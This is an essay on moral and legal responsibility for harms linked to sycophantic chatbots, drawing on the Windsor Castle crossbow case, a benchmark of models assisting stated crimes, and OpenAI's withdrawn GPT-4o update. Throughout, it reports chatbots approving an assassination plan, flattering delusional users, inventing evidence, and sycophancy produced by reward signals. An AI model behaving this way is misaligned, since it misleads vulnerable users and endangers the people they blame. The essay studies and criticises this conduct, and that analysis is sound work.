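On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later assured him he could do it.

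Chail seems to have come up with the plan himself. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. Prosecutors charged only him, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

If Sarai had been a woman who meant what she wrote, she would clearly have been an accomplice. Chail told her his target, and she approved. For Kutz, it would be enough that she intended to encourage him and that he read her messages. Gardner would also ask whether her messages had any effect. They may well have, since Chail went back to Sarai for reassurance that he would succeed.

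But Sarai probably didn't intend anything. A man on his way to a fight might open a fortune cookie, read "Be bold today" and feel encouraged, but the bakery has not encouraged him to fight. Sarai's replies were much more specific because they responded to what Chail had said about the Queen, but a system can produce a fitting reply to a plan without aiming to advance it. If Sarai had any aim, it was probably to please Chail, and it might have praised a plan to become a gardener just as warmly. Whether an AI system could deserve blame is a further question, but this evidence hardly supports calling Sarai an accomplice.

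Chail received the same encouragement whether or not the chatbot intended it, so there is good reason to worry about such replies and to hold someone responsible for preventing them. But that is not enough to call the chatbot complicit, because we ask about an accomplice's intentions to separate people who join in a wrong from people and things that merely affect it.

### How often models help with a stated crime

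Chail used a fairly primitive companion chatbot. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten widely used general-purpose models responded to users who wanted help with a crime. The paper calls such help "complicit facilitation".

The researchers started from real court judgments in China and the United States. They had a language model rewrite the facts of each case as a first-person story, then add a request based on one of 50 criminal aims that legal experts had listed, such as getting tools or inventing an excuse. This produced 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. GPT-4o then rated whether each reply helped. Its scoring was more than 96% accurate when checked against human raters.

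GPT-4o helped with about 43% of the requests in both countries. Magistral performed worst, helping with 85% of the Chinese requests and 75% of the American ones. A small Llama model helped with only 15% to 17%, mostly because it refused curtly, without explanation. GPT-4o gave both a warning and a lawful alternative in 43% of its replies to the Chinese requests but only 24% of its replies to the American ones.

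The models helped more often with requests about the user's state of mind, such as strengthening his resolve, than with requests about practical matters such as time and place. For GPT-4o, the gap was roughly ten percentage points in the Chinese cases and seven in the American ones. The models also helped less often with violent crimes than with non-violent ones. Safety training may therefore have made them more sensitive to weapons and violence than to users who want to be told they are right.

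The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Requests about state of mind included requests for help denying a guilty intention, so the gap doesn't measure encouragement alone. Many requests also came after the crime, from users who wanted an excuse. Gardner would exclude these, because nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over. Nobody in the study acted on the replies, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

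Wang and colleagues also use "complicit" loosely. They measured whether a model gave help, but not whether it intended anything or whether the help would have made a difference. The users in their test announced a crime, whereas Martin never mentioned violence and Soelberg's published chats contain no discussion of killing his mother. A model could therefore pass the test and still tell Martin every night that his instincts are good.

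### A company that has never heard of Neil

It is hard to treat the company as the accomplice instead. It is made up of people who have intentions, but they intended to sell a pleasant product, and none of them knew about Neil.

In most American courts, this would defeat a criminal charge of complicity. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes a man who told two burglars about the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's house. The California Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury should have decided whether he meant to help with the burglary, not just whether he knew about it. English courts have sometimes required only knowledge, but a company that has never read Martin's chats doesn't have that either.

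American courts often make an exception for someone already helping with one crime, and hold him responsible for further crimes he should have foreseen. One Californian sent men to get information "at any cost". One of them shot the man who had it, and the court upheld the Californian's conviction for murder. English courts had a similar rule until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court required intention. The exception wouldn't cover Martin's chatbot, because asking your brother what he did with the money is not a crime.

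Kadish asks whether complicity should require intention. He imagines a bedridden employee who needs papers from his employer's safe and gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. The employee doesn't want a burglary, but he knows there is a serious risk of one and thinks it worth taking. The burglar later empties the safe. Legally, the employee isn't an accomplice, yet if he had recklessly caused a death with his car, he could be guilty of manslaughter. Kadish sees no good reason why recklessly helping someone to do harm should always be treated differently from recklessly causing it.

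One common reason for not punishing people who recklessly help with a crime is that they could not go about their business if they had to worry about what everyone else might do with their help. Glanville Williams gave the example of a taxi driver who suspects that his passenger is up to no good. Kadish replies that we could limit liability to people who consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as we already do when they cause harm directly. He concludes that resistance comes mainly from an individualist belief that other people's crimes are not our responsibility unless we make them so. He questions that belief, but he doesn't want a new crime of reckless complicity because he thinks America already overuses its criminal law.

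The bedridden employee is a better model for an AI company than Dave. A company that makes its chatbot more agreeable because customers like it, knowing that this will strengthen some dangerous suspicions, risks other people's safety for its own convenience. Unlike the employee, who knew his burglar, the company doesn't know who will do the harm, just like the locksmith who fits a faulty lock. Kadish mentions a closer case, a police officer who leaves a loaded gun in a schoolyard.

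The gun comparison has limits, because a loaded gun in a schoolyard has no benefits to weigh against the danger. Kadish also discusses a New York law against giving someone the means to commit a crime when you believe he probably intends one. The law covers practical help but not encouraging words, apparently because legislators worried more about discouraging lawful speech. Much amplification consists only of encouraging words.

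The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They alleged that the companies had helped the group by knowingly letting it use their sites to recruit and raise money. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that aiding someone else's wrongdoing means taking part in it consciously and culpably, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user. The companies' recommendation software matched content to users regardless of what the content was, and nothing tied the sites closely to this attack.

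An AI company could rely on much of this reasoning. It also offers a general service to a huge number of people, knowing that some of them are dangerous, and a sycophantic chatbot is similarly indifferent to content, since it will agree with almost anyone about almost anything. But the social media companies passed on what the Islamic State had written, whereas the chatbot wrote the reply telling Martin he was right and tailored it to his suspicion. Indifference to content also made the recommendation software look innocent, but Neil would be complaining about that same indifference in a chatbot Martin confided in. The justices also left room for cases in which a provider gives unusual help or sells especially dangerous goods. *Taamneh* therefore makes it hard to hold a company liable as an accomplice, but it doesn't prevent a court from finding that the company was itself careless.

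### When the user is not to blame

A person can be complicit only in someone else's wrong. If Martin is psychotic and not to blame for hitting Neil, it might seem that no one can be complicit in what he did, and that those who encouraged the most vulnerable users would therefore escape blame.

Criminal law avoids this result with the doctrine of innocent agency. If a woman hands a nurse poison labelled as medicine and the nurse gives it to a patient, the nurse has committed no crime and the woman is the murderer. *Innocent Agency and Causation* (Williams, 1992) explains that the law treats her as having done it herself, not as an accessory to something that wasn't a crime. If a business rival of Neil's spent six weeks persuading a psychotic Martin that his brother was about to kill him, the rival could be guilty of the attack as if he had thrown the punch.

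The doctrine is much less suited to a company. Williams thinks it applies only where we can regard the innocent person's act as the instigator's own. The rival is using Martin as a weapon, but a company whose chatbot agreed with him isn't using him to hurt anyone. Similarly, a gang leader who recruits a safecracker without realising the man is insane hasn't committed the theft through him in this sense, because the leader wasn't exploiting his condition. The doctrine would cover an AI company only if somebody there wanted the attack, and there is no sign of that in any known case.

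We don't need the doctrine to blame the company. When we excuse someone, we usually mean that he did something wrong but wasn't to blame for it. Even if psychosis fully excuses Martin, he still wronged Neil, who had done nothing to deserve it, and the company could be morally complicit in that wrong. And since Martin's decision doesn't break the causal chain if he was psychotic, it may be easier to say that the company contributed to the injury directly, without calling it an accomplice.

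Delusion often excuses someone only in part. The judge who sentenced Chail accepted that he had become psychotic, but found that his thoughts of killing had begun earlier. A user like Chail may therefore be vulnerable and still share the guilt with people who encourage him.

### When the user harms himself

A person who takes his own life has arguably wronged nobody, and few people would blame someone who did so in a crisis. Suicide is also not a crime in the United States or Britain. Someone who encourages it therefore can't be complicit in another person's crime, and if he has done wrong, the wrong is his own. Two American cases show how courts have treated people who encouraged someone already inclined to die.

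Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in Massachusetts in 2014. He had attempted suicide before, and at first she urged him to get help, but later she sent him many messages encouraging him to go through with it. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. According to a message she later sent a friend, she told him over the phone to go back. She did not call for help. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

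The judge found Carter guilty because of what she did after Roy stopped, not because of her weeks of encouraging messages. He thought Roy had broken the chain of events himself by stopping. This suggests that encouraging someone who is already inclined to act is worst when his resolve has failed. Soelberg's doubt about the vodka bottle was such a moment on a smaller scale.

The case applies only partly to chatbots. Carter knew Roy well, knew that he was in immediate danger and could have called his family. The court also thought that her influence over him at the end was close to coercion. A chatbot may have similar influence over a lonely user, but that claim would need evidence.

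*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* concerned a Minnesota nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman and befriended people who were thinking of killing themselves. Two of them, a man in England and a woman in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court struck down the ban on advising and encouraging because it restricted too much speech. The court kept the ban on assisting, and held that assisting could include speech that gives a person what they need to carry out the act. The courts later upheld the nurse's conviction for assisting the man's suicide, but not his conviction for attempting to assist the woman's.

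By this standard, a chatbot that tells a user he is right to despair is encouraging him, and one that gives him instructions is assisting him. The same distinction separates some of the cases involving violence. Soelberg's published chats mostly contain encouragement, whereas prosecutors in the Florida State University case allege that ChatGPT gave practical advice. OpenAI describes that advice as widely available facts.

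The Minnesota court was deciding what a state may punish, not what is morally wrong. Melchert-Dinkel lied to desperate people about who he was and pretended that he would die with them. Even if he had given no practical help, most of us would think he had done something terrible.

### Who would be Martin's accomplice?

Judging the five versions of Martin's chatbot is easier if we imagine Dave giving the same replies. This time he bears Neil no ill will and just likes to agree with people. The verdicts below use Lepora and Goodin's test, which doesn't require Dave to share Martin's purpose.

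| What Dave does | If Martin never mentions violence | If Martin says he might hit Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces the suspicion | Not complicit, though careless if he had no good reason for it | Complicit in the assault if he raises the theft after hearing the threat |
| Repeats it | Not complicit | Complicit only if his summaries come across as approval |
| Raises Martin's confidence | Complicit in a false accusation if he should have had doubts | Complicit in the assault |
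| Extends the suspicion | Complicit in a false accusation, and more seriously, because he invented part of it | Complicit in the assault, and more so for advising Martin to go alone |
| Leaves it unchallenged | Probably not complicit, because the letter makes a demand that could be fair | Not complicit in the assault through the letter, though he may have had a duty to speak up or warn Neil |

Martin never mentions violence in the original story, so in every version Dave is complicit in the punch only if he should have foreseen it. If he knew that Martin had a temper and had hit people before, he should have foreseen it, at least in the versions where he raises Martin's confidence or extends the suspicion. An American criminal court would require more, and would probably acquit Dave even if Martin had said beforehand that he would throw the punch, unless Dave wanted it to happen.

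We can't simply transfer these verdicts to the chatbot, because it may have no knowledge or purposes. The company has both, but it knows about users in general, not about Martin. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, the company could still be complicit to some degree if it knew, or should have known, that its chatbot was strengthening suspicions that lead to violence. Complicity is most plausible if the chatbot raises users' confidence or extends their beliefs, because those replies add something to the suspicion. Under Kutz's theory, the company wouldn't be complicit, because nobody there intended to encourage an attack.

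"Accomplice" is an awkward word for such a company, even when it deserves blame. An accomplice joins in a particular wrong by a particular person, while the company made one decision about how agreeable its chatbot would be, long before Martin opened it. Gardner's arms dealer has to answer for his own sales, whatever his customers and rivals do, and so does a company for what it chose to release. If it was careless, it wronged Neil by exposing him to a danger it should have reduced. We can blame it for that without showing that Martin was guilty or that anybody wanted Neil hurt.

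## Whether the company or the system can be blamed

Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's reply to Martin before he does, and the company may be unable to explain, even afterwards, why the chatbot wrote it. Anyone who calls the company careless has to explain how it can be at fault for words that nobody there chose.

Voinea, Register and colleagues try to do this in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). Their title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel whose hero kills himself. Reports of more suicides among young men followed its publication. Few people would now call Goethe a killer, and Voinea, Register and colleagues ask whether a chatbot's maker can use the same excuse.

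### Novels, games and chatbots

The paper treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, an idea taken from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared readers of fiction to children playing doctor using a cup as a stethoscope. A user can likewise treat the chatbot's text as the words of a friend or lover without believing that such a person exists. A woman called Ayrin, who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend, said she didn't believe he was real but that he had real effects on her life.

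If chatbots are a kind of fiction, we can compare their makers with the makers of other kinds:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's control | Complete before publication, almost none afterwards | Sets the rules and can update them | Sets the personality and limits, and can change both at any time |
| User's control | Can only interpret the story | Makes choices within the rules | Shapes the character and the whole conversation |
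| Stopping points | Chapters and a last page | Levels or missions, though some online worlds never stop | None |
| What the maker can observe | Very little | Players' behaviour, mostly in aggregate | Individual conversations as they happen |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies are more responsible than novelists for what happens, even though novelists decide every word and AI companies share control of the content with their users. They argue that an AI company can do more to monitor people and intervene than a novelist or a game company can. Goethe couldn't watch his readers or rewrite the copies on their shelves. The makers of the online game League of Legends could track abusive players and build automatic responses to them.

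### The argument in five steps

1. Everyone has a moral duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm.
2. AI companies can foresee general kinds of harm, because they can monitor conversations and because some risks are obvious from the design.
3. They keep control after release. When Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, for example, it changed them.
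4. They deliberately blur the line between fiction and reality. A chatbot may tell a user that it missed him, remember his life story, flatter him, and appear on a screen that looks like his messages from friends.
5. A company that fails to take reasonable steps is therefore to blame for the harm that results, even if nobody intended it or could have predicted the particular reply.

The first premise is too broad on its own. Neil's bank could foresee that some bank statements will start family quarrels, but it isn't to blame for those quarrels. The word "reasonable" in the conclusion therefore has to distinguish the bank from a careless AI company, and what is reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Voinea and colleagues accept this and don't demand zero harm, though they think a company should withdraw a chatbot if the remaining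 danger outweighs its benefits. In their abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that companies are responsible "when chatbot use leads to harm", which their argument doesn't support.

### Controlling a rate without controlling a reply

An AI company can make its chatbot agree with users less often, but it can't dictate any one reply. Amplification usually builds up over many replies, so the company's control over how often the chatbot agrees matters more. Its lack of control over individual replies would be a good defence if the harm came from a single unusual one.

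Suppose Martin gets one reply a night for six weeks and the chatbot backs his suspicion half the time. He can expect about 21 endorsements in 42 nights. If better training cut the rate to 5%, he could expect about two. The company can't choose which nights the chatbot endorses his suspicion, but it has largely chosen how many endorsements a user like Martin can expect. In practice, one bad reply makes the next more likely, so some users will get far more endorsements than the average and others far fewer.

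Neil would still have trouble proving that the company's choice led to his injury. Suppose the company's design raises the share of suspicious users whom the chatbot encourages from 20% to 50%. Of every 50 users it encourages, 20 would have been encouraged under the safer design too, and 30 would not. If we know nothing else about Martin, there is a 60% chance that he is one of the 30. So the company's choice may not have made a difference to Neil, though it certainly exposed people like him to a greater risk.

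Companies also have some control over individual conversations. OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations to safer models by October 2025, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it may cut off users it detects trying to plan violence. But Voinea and colleagues concede that monitoring software handles sarcasm and context poorly, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up.

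Martin would get past any filter for threats, because he never makes one. But his chatbot keeps agreeing with accusations against people who aren't there to answer them. The company could find that fault without reading his messages, by testing the chatbot before release with a few hundred invented users like him.

### Users who aren't pretending

Make-believe describes Ayrin well, but not Soelberg, who seems to have believed everything he said about his mother. It also doesn't describe several people in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. It advised the recruiter to warn national security agencies, which is advice someone would give in a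 game only if both players knew it was a game.

Voinea and colleagues have a partial answer. They call chatbots "leaky" fiction because their design weakens the barrier between the story and real life, and they expect some vulnerable users to lose track of that barrier. This may well happen to people who start out with a pretend boyfriend. Martin, however, asked a question about a bank account and got an answer, without ever starting a story.

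He may also know that he is talking to a machine, and trust it more for that reason. Believing that a chatbot is a person is a different mistake from believing what it says about your brother, and the second mistake led to Neil's broken jaw. Character.AI, a companion app, warns users that "everything Characters say is made up". A company that sells its chatbot as a source of answers could hardly put that warning under every reply.

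The argument still works without the fiction, because the duty of care, the foreseeable harm and the continuing control don't depend on it. But the fourth premise needs to be replaced. The new premise might be that companies build chatbots whose agreement looks like an informed second opinion, even though the chatbots would have agreed with almost anything.

If anything, the company is in a worse position than a novelist, who can say that his readers knew the story was invented. The company can't say that about an answer to whether Neil took the money. A better comparison than Goethe is an accountant who tells all his clients that their business partners are probably cheating them, because clients like to hear it.

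### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame for what a learning machine does. The classic case for this view is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that we normally blame whoever had control. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This way of assigning blame doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagined a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office block and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The building's staff did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could no longer predict what the lift would do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either, and that we couldn't realistically give up such machines.

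Matthias also anticipated the appeal to rates. He wrote in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee against errors, so we can't use it to decide who is responsible for one. That seems right about the half hour on the 34th floor. But in another footnote he accepted that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising the dangers. He set this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for a company whose chatbot flatters people.

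His argument also fits chatbots less well than lifts. The lift keeps learning after the manufacturer has installed it. A chatbot's replies depend partly on the user's messages and stored memories, but its underlying model changes mainly when the company updates it. People at the company choose the training goals and decide when the model is ready and what to monitor. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* makes a similar argument about AI in general, tracing responsibility gaps to the way people delegate tasks rather than to the complexity of the machines.

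If a company tests its chatbot carefully and the chatbot still harms someone in a way no prudent person would have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people would still have to answer for the harm. He discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation, because he caused the kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. Many people help to build and run an AI system, so Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsibility for its harms.

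This view separates having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it, which suits the Soelberg case. If ChatGPT's replies contributed to Suzanne Adams's death, OpenAI would owe her family an account of those replies, even if it had done nothing wrong. Her estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history.

### What OpenAI could foresee

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update aimed to please users by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which could also describe Martin's six weeks.

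OpenAI's account shows how human choices produced the problem. During reinforcement learning, developers score a model's replies using several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and well liked. For this update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

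OpenAI's formal tests generally showed good results, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It relied on the results, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe clearer warnings. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. A researcher had identified the general risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a burst of emails from people who thought ChatGPT was helping them understand the mysteries of the universe, and Altman asked staff to look into them.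 Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

OpenAI replaced the April update with its March version. Altman had publicly said that the last couple of updates, which included the March version, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

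The April launch is partly defensible, because the testers' doubts were vague, warnings look clearer in hindsight, and OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Keeping a version that its own chief executive had called too sycophantic is harder to excuse. By the time Soelberg asked about the vodka bottle in July, OpenAI had published its account of how GPT-4o could validate doubts and raise mental health concerns.

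That account didn't mention users attacking other people, but a company that knows its product can fuel anger and urge impulsive acts can easily foresee that a user might hurt someone else. Chail's conversations with Sarai had also been public for two years.

### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be about 560,000 people in a given week.

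The 560,000 figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. Many of those counted would have been ill anyway, and some were probably well, because searching for something rare produces false alarms, as OpenAI warns. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system may also have missed people who hid their symptoms.

Newer evidence measures different things, so it doesn't update the 0.07% figure. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on cases at one large medical centre, 61% of which involved people in their first episode of psychosis. That percentage describes the patients and doesn't measure how common such cases are among users. OpenAI has since published results for a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on which safe responses improved by 52% in test cases involving harm to others, but this figure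 describes only the model's replies.

To foresee the harm, a company only has to know that people with delusions are using its chatbot and that agreement could make them worse, whether or not ChatGPT caused these illnesses. OpenAI published its estimate after Soelberg's death, so the estimate can't show what the company knew in July. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in the spring OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. But it didn't need to search them to work out that many of its hundreds of millions of users would have delusions. Excusing a company because it didn't look would also give it a reason not to look.

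The same publication is good evidence that OpenAI had enough control over this behaviour to change it a good deal once it tried. OpenAI ran two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. As scored by its automated grader, the August version behaved as intended 27% of the time and the new one 92%. OpenAI set and marked this test itself, and clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller but still substantial improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies.

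### Many hands

It is much harder to say who at OpenAI was to blame. So many people influence an AI system that it is very difficult to trace its behaviour to any one of them, which Porter, Ryan and Morgan call the problem of "many hands". *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that when we look for an individual to blame, the responsibility gap is just this older problem.

OpenAI thinks, for example, that several changes in its April update may together have made the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The engineer who improved the model's memory can say his part worked, the analyst can say she reported the trial accurately, and the testers can say they spoke up. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this "mutual deflection", and each excuse might be true.

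After a study linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse mental and social outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. According to a fuller version of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article, posted by the MIT Media Lab, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The company acted on the suggestion only months later, after reports that some users had suffered badly.

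But if nobody had the job of checking what the changes did together, the people running the company were at fault for that. We can also blame the company as a body, because it has goals and ways of making decisions, and it could have decided differently. One of the company's goals, whoever drafted it, was to have 5% more daily users by the end of 2025. In October of that year, the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and linked to a memo that included this goal.

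Individuals can still be to blame when the company is. A manager who overrules a warning is more blameworthy than an engineer who never heard it. *Find the Gap* adds that large organisations often shield their staff from the people they harm, so the staff who could feel blame never meet anyone entitled to blame them.

### Can the chatbot itself be blamed?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. We don't blame a man who injures someone during an epileptic seizure, because his movements don't express anything he is committed to. Keshet thinks commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.

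Keshet thinks language models have neither. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because we read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. He thinks the same is true of a chatbot's sentences. The model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then picks one partly by chance, which he does not count as choosing.

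Parts of this argument are weak. Hardly anyone would say a chatbot chooses freely just because its output is random. Keshet also says developers use sampling only after training. That is true of the stage when a model learns to predict text, but not of the reinforcement learning OpenAI describes, in which the model writes its own replies and the developers reward the better ones. And describing a brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities would not show that a person never acts for a reason.

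*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the wider debate into two camps. One holds that an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support reasoning and moral judgement. The other denies that current systems qualify, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentions or the ability to act for reasons. Someone can hold both views, since believing that a machine could deserve blame in principle doesn't require thinking that ChatGPT does.

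*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. Companies aren't conscious, so it is hard to blame OpenAI as a body but excuse ChatGPT because it isn't conscious. The difference may be that a company has people who can understand a complaint, answer it and change what the company does next.

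Sycophancy is a better reason not to blame Martin's chatbot. If he returned after the assault and said that it had misled him about Neil, it would probably apologise. If he said instead that it had been right all along, it would probably agree with that too. Accepting blame requires standing by some view of what one did, and a chatbot that adopts whatever view the user brings can't do that. This argument gets weaker as chatbots become less sycophantic. It would be harder to rule out blaming a system that held a consistent position under pressure and could explain why.

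Blaming the system would not excuse the company, because blaming one party doesn't reduce what another deserves. Even if ChatGPT could deserve blame, OpenAI would still have trained it, released it and profited from it. AIhub warns that calling such systems moral agents gives people a way to deflect responsibility, which is plausible as a prediction about public relations. A company could retire the blamed model and announce that the party responsible was gone, while the people who had set its training goals went on to set them for the next one.

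## What a duty not to amplify would require

We can't call an AI company careless without some idea of what a careful one would have done. "Don't amplify dangerous beliefs" is too vague to build a chatbot by. It could mean any of five duties, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. Add no false support for the belief, such as an invented fact.
2. Don't make the user surer than the evidence justifies.
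3. Challenge the belief.
4. Interrupt the conversation and refer the user to help.
5. Warn other people who may be in danger.

The company, not the chatbot, would owe these duties. Since the company can't dictate any one reply, it could owe at most reasonable care to make lapses rare.

Martin is too easy a test, because we know that Neil stole nothing. The company doesn't know that, and its rules have to work for users who are right and for users whose beliefs are none of its business. Four other people might open the same chatbot:

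- Grace believes God has called her to give up her job and join a convent.
- Priya works in accounts and suspects her manager of paying invoices from a supplier that doesn't exist. She is right but can't prove it yet.
- Leo is in a manic episode. He has barely slept for four nights and wants to sell his flat to fund a battery that never runs down.
- Frank has supported one political party all his life. He wants a leaflet saying that the other party is wrecking the country and secretly plans to abolish the state pension.

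| Duty | Grace | Priya | Leo | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add no false support | No invented signs from God | No invented evidence, which could discredit her later | No fake calculations showing that the battery works | No made-up quotations from opponents |
| Don't raise confidence too far | Hard to apply, because people disagree about what counts as evidence | Costs her a little encouragement | No praise for a breakthrough | Works for the pension claim, less well for "wrecking the country" |
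| Challenge | Intrusive unless she asks | Could talk her out of a true report | Might help early on | Fair on facts, preachy on values |
| Interrupt and refer | Insulting | Insulting, and handy for her manager | Probably what he needs | Treats politics as an illness |
| Warn others | Nobody is in danger | Could tip off her manager | His family might help, but he would lose his privacy | Amounts to political surveillance |

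### Inventing nothing

A chatbot can avoid inventing evidence without knowing whether the user is right. Priya needs this protection even though her suspicion is correct. If the chatbot makes up an accounting rule that her manager supposedly broke, and she cites it in her complaint, he can use the mistake to discredit everything else she found.

The duty barely burdens honest users, because nobody is worse off for not receiving a fake fact. It needs an exception for fiction and for guesses that the chatbot labels as guesses. It would have ruled out the theory that Neil's wife was helping him, and the hidden messages that ChatGPT claimed to find in Soelberg's restaurant receipt.

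A duty to avoid falsehoods would not go far enough. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot restricted to true statements still misled users by choosing which truths to mention. A chatbot can also reinforce a user's beliefs without inventing evidence, for example by telling him every night that his instincts are good.

### Matching confidence to the evidence

Suppose Martin pastes the bank statements into an AI chat, says he suspects Neil, and gets the answer that theft is 80% likely. Another relative pastes in the same statements, says he trusts Neil, and gets an answer of 20%. A brother's suspicion might be some evidence, so the two answers needn't be identical. But a gap of 60 points mostly reflects what each man wanted to hear.

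The second duty would require the company to keep that gap small. The company could measure the gap on invented pairs of users, without knowing who is guilty, which makes the duty unusually practical. The duty also addresses the main failure in Martin's case.

Priya would get less encouragement. The chatbot might say that, on the evidence she has, fraud is about as likely as not, which is less than she hoped for. But it could also suggest checking whether the supplier is a registered company, and the answer would help her more than praise would.

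Grace's case is harder because she may regard an answered prayer as evidence, while the engineers who train the chatbot may not. If the engineers set the standard for evidence, one company is taking sides on religion with hundreds of millions of people. The best reply probably avoids judging her belief. It could explain how convents admit new members and what her church teaches about recognising a calling, without telling her that God has definitely called her, a claim many believers would distrust from a machine.

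Frank's leaflet contains a claim about pensions, which the chatbot can check, and a claim about the state of the country, which depends heavily on values. The duty applies fully to the pensions claim. People often disagree about where the boundary between these two kinds of claim lies, and a company that draws it unfairly could affect the result of an election.

### Challenging the user

*The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, a mostly Google-based team, examines what would make a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate. It sets a low bar, requiring only that the relationship not be inappropriate, and takes four values from human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Flourishing means having room to grow as a person. If everyone in our lives always agreed with us, we would rarely think about where we had gone wrong. A chatbot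 might be worse than a fawning friend, because it may be unable to disagree even though its humanlike manner suggests it could.

This is a good reason to build chatbots that can disagree, but a weaker reason to make them disagree with Grace. Manzini and colleagues say it would be hard to defend requiring everyone to use an assistant for self-improvement. They leave open whether assistants should serve what users want now or serve users' longer-term interests, which might sometimes mean challenging users' beliefs.

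Their four values also mainly concern what is good for the user, and Neil isn't part of Martin's relationship with the chatbot. The best argument for challenging Martin is fairness to Neil, who can't answer Martin's accusation. That argument gets stronger as Martin gets closer to acting on the accusation, and it doesn't apply to Grace, who isn't accusing anyone.

The main objection is that software often has to take people at their word. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, imagines a spreadsheet that rejects your expected income because you earned half as much last year. You know a contract is coming, but the program has no record of it and directs you to a page about human biases. Something similar happened when Caulfield used a tool he had built to look up film scenes. He described a scene from *Romancing the Stone* as it played on his television, and the AI model told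 him he was probably misremembering it. He concludes that no rule can make a model correct users whenever they are wrong, because sometimes the model is wrong instead. He also says that people have a right to be wrong.

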